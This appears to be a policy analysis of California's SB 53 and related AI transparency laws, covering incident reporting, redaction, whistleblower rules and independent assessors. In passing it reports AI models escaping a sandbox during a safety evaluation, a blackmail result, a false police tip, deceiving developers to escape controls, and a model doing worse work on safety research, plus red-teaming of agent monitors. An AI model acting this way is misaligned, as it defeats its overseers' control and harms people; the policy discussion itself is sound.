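SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They can include this information in a system card.

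| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| What the public gets | Framework; summary of risk assessments at release | Framework and similar information | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| What only officials get | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Incident reports | Full framework and model report; incident reports |
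| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of yearly sales |

New York's law can't yet have had much effect. The EU's code gives the public less information than California's law does. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only its safety chapter, but the AI Act applies to both companies.

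A fine of $1 million is small for these companies. At its August 2026 rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes. If the fine were the only cost of hiding an incident and the chance of exposure were 50%, a developer would save money on average by staying silent whenever reporting cost more than $500,000. More than the fine, what probably deters concealment is that SB 53 makes it illegal, which lets employees report it as a violation.

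SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees who discover a problem have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow definition to late amendments.

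### Findings the law doesn't reach

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services if it involved death, injury, or harm on that scale. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

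Under these definitions, Anthropic probably had no duty to publish the blackmail result or the false police tip, and OpenAI probably had no duty to disclose that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research. SB 53 therefore does little to stop an official who wants to discourage such disclosures.

The law also did not require a report of the break-in at Hugging Face. A state emergency official told a hearing in August 2026 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the local news site Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that nobody had died and that the models had escaped during a safety evaluation. Everything OpenAI and Anthropic published about their break-ins that summer was therefore voluntary under California law. Meta disclosed a similar escape within days of OpenAI's disclosure, so fear of the consequences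 did not keep every rival from disclosing.

OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that it was the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. Its proposal would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. OpenAI had an interest in this change because it had already faced embarrassment for disclosing such a break-in, and competitors would have to disclose theirs.

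SB 53 also gives developers no immunity for what they report. The state may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The possibility of federal sharing would matter to a company worried about the Pentagon.

### The first year of SB 53

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. This is the clearest sign that the laws changed what companies publish. The change was mostly in what the frameworks contained, since twelve companies had already published them after the Seoul summit. The institute said the new frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who could stop a release. It was still urging Mistral, Alibaba and Z.ai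 to publish a full framework.

The institute's information-sharing grades for the leading companies also moved slightly closer together in the first half of 2026. This is only weak evidence that the companies were converging on a legal standard, because the grades depend on many other things.

Watchdogs soon alleged breaches. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only when high hacking ability came with long-range autonomy, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). In September the same group complained about the Astra models, saying OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI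 may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

Nobody outside the state government can easily tell whether companies obey the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

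California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 15 he sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The complaint's title page cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53 (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

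The lawsuit could encourage or discourage disclosure. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, and a developer can avoid that accusation by making fewer reassuring claims. But the state also says OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI itself had described such signs in August, in an account that SB 53 did not require. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the next account should include only what the law requires.

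These laws also change which officials' reactions matter to developers. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the state's emergency services office reviews the incidents that companies report. A developer that complies has less reason to care how the White House reacts to its published test results and more reason to care how California and EU officials treat companies that admit mistakes.

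### Attempts to override the states

Federal law could remove these duties. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general opposed a plan to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left the plan out of the bill. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

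The three state laws have survived so far. In November 2026, Ziosi et al. (2026) were still advising California on how to carry out SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, and hoped the state's experiment would inform federal policy. SB 53 gives way where federal law overrides it, and the emergency office may let companies follow an equally strict federal reporting rule instead. If federal law overrode the state laws without such a rule to replace them, disclosure in the United States would be voluntary again, and the White House's opinion of it would matter much more.

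### Anthropic's proposal and Andreessen Horowitz's alternative

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a law much like the one California passed two months later. The largest developers would publish a safety framework and a system card, with sensitive details removed, and lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic suggested exempting smaller companies, perhaps those with annual revenue below about $100 million or research and capital spending below about $1 billion. The paper's best argument was that a legal requirement would prevent companies from later withdrawing their disclosures, which people fear developers will do when officials turn hostile.

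In *AI Model Facts*, Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz proposed a much shorter list. Developers would publish a fact sheet giving a model's release date, the date its training data ends, the languages it supports, the company's headquarters, its terms of service and its scores on standard benchmarks. Anything further would remain voluntary. He argued that a large company can spread the burden of a disclosure law across thousands of lawyers, while a start-up may not even have a general counsel, and that 50 different state laws would make this worse.

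Cost is a weak objection to SB 53 in particular. A start-up that never trains a model above the computing threshold doesn't have to publish anything. One that does, but earns less than $500 million, has to publish only basic information such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, which is close to Perault's own list. His objection about conflicting state rules is stronger, although California, New York and Illinois have broadly similar laws.

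Perault also raised a constitutional objection. American courts generally let governments compel companies to disclose commercial information if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is reasonable. A federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report on their content policies, and part of another that made online services assess risks to children, because both required companies to express opinions. Perault thinks a requirement to forecast AI risks would fail for the same reason.

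SB 53 requires summaries of both assessments and results. A judgement that the risk of catastrophe is "low" looks more like an opinion than a test score does, so the law may be partly open to this objection. Official hostility could strengthen the objection. If senior officials keep calling risk findings fear-mongering, a company that wants to stop publishing them could cite the dispute as evidence that the findings are controversial.

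Both proposals suit their proposers. Anthropic already published what it wanted the law to require, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups. But the proposals would affect a developer that feared officials very differently. Perault's fact sheet includes no dangerous-capability results or misalignment findings, so that developer would be free to stop disclosing them.

### Redaction

SB 53 lets developers remove details from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years.

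Shortly before the law passed, Hattingh (2025) warned in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that trade secret exemptions could make a document meaningless. Almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and its secrecy has commercial value. If a developer invented an efficient safety test that competitors could copy from the basic idea alone, it could lawfully remove the whole description, and readers would not know whether the test was any good. A company could also label an embarrassing passage a trade secret, since nobody would be likely to challenge the claim.

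Hattingh proposed that developers should not be able to withhold a trade secret if the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk, and that the state should have a procedure for contesting redactions. He thought legislators should act early, because the Constitution protects trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could owe a company compensation for taking its property if the agency disclosed pesticide data it had promised to keep confidential. If AI companies get used to broad secrecy, they could argue that a stricter law breaks a similar promise. xAI has already sued over a separate California law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

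The duty to explain each redaction helps a little, because visible redactions invite questions. But a developer can hide detail more easily by leaving it out, so that there is no redaction to explain. SB 53 requires only a summary, and a committee analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the law sets no particular standards for one.

### Vague promises and skipped tests

Because SB 53 makes companies follow their own frameworks, a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many companies said only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. The paper adds that it is legally unclear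 what counts as violating a framework, as OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project soon showed.

The scores are low partly because the test is demanding and the field is young. A company that adopted all of its competitors' best practices would score 54%, so the industry could do much better using methods that already exist. But a developer that copied the most specific commitments would also give the attorney general more to enforce. This could make the legal minimum the norm even if no official ever criticised a system card.

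So far, the leading companies have not cut their disclosures to the legal minimum. Anthropic and OpenAI both published misalignment findings in autumn 2026 that SB 53 did not clearly require. This is good evidence against a rapid collapse in voluntary disclosure, but both companies were unusually open before the law existed. Meta and xAI, which published less, will be more informative cases.

A duty to disclose results can also discourage testing, as in the economists' models of firms that prefer not to know. SB 53 could have this effect because it requires developers to publish the assessments they carry out under their own frameworks, so a company that promises fewer tests has fewer results to report. The EU's code reduces the problem by having signatories use qualified external evaluators, and Illinois requires an annual independent audit. An auditor checking compliance can catch a company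 that skipped a promised test, but may be unable to object if the company never promised one.

### Telling officials instead of the public

Information that goes only to officials helps them prepare for danger, but outside researchers can't use it to check a company's claims. According to CalMatters (2025), Californians cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and even legislators may receive redacted versions. Starting in January 2027, the emergency office must produce an annual summary without company names.

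The federal arrangement is more secretive. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said the framework was not a licence. But that month the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare in October called the result a licensing system in practice. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

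Early access could make official hostility less damaging, since officials who have tested a model themselves may be less likely to call its developer's warnings exaggerated. But it could also make developers more cautious in public, because a company that needs the government's goodwill to release a model on time has a reason not to publish findings that officials want kept quiet. Outsiders can't tell which effect is stronger, because they don't know what developers hand over or what officials ask of them.

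Private reporting doesn't have to replace public reporting. Anthropic briefed the White House about its models' unintended actions in October and also published an account. Britain's AI Security Institute gets early access to some models and publishes many of its results. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could give sensitive information about unreleased models to regulators and auditors first, then publish some of it after a short delay. The delay is harmless if someone sets a publication date, but without one a developer can tell the public that the government has been fully informed and publish nothing more.

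### Assessors who write their own reports

Independent assessors could publish what a developer would prefer to keep quiet. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that assessors usually work in the developer's offices, with roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees. Inspectors already work this way in banks, nuclear plants and meat factories. The assessors would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the assessors would tell readers whether the removals affected their conclusions. This would address much of Hattingh's complaint about redaction.

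Two early trials suggest the idea is workable. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Amodei has since committed Anthropic to hosting assessors on an ongoing basis, and Altman has promised employee-like access at OpenAI.

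The OpenAI investigation also shows that a developer can control a report without editing it, by limiting what the investigators examine. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the failures. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, praised the report but said it "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures".

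Those failures are central to the case California brought in November, so other developers' lawyers will probably want similar limits. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on legal protections and on what happens if a court demands the findings. But as long as hosting assessors is voluntary, a developer that fears officials can narrow the next assessment or cancel it. Illinois has removed part of that choice by requiring an annual audit, but its auditors need only check whether a company complies with the law. An embedded assessor could look for dangers the law doesn't mention.
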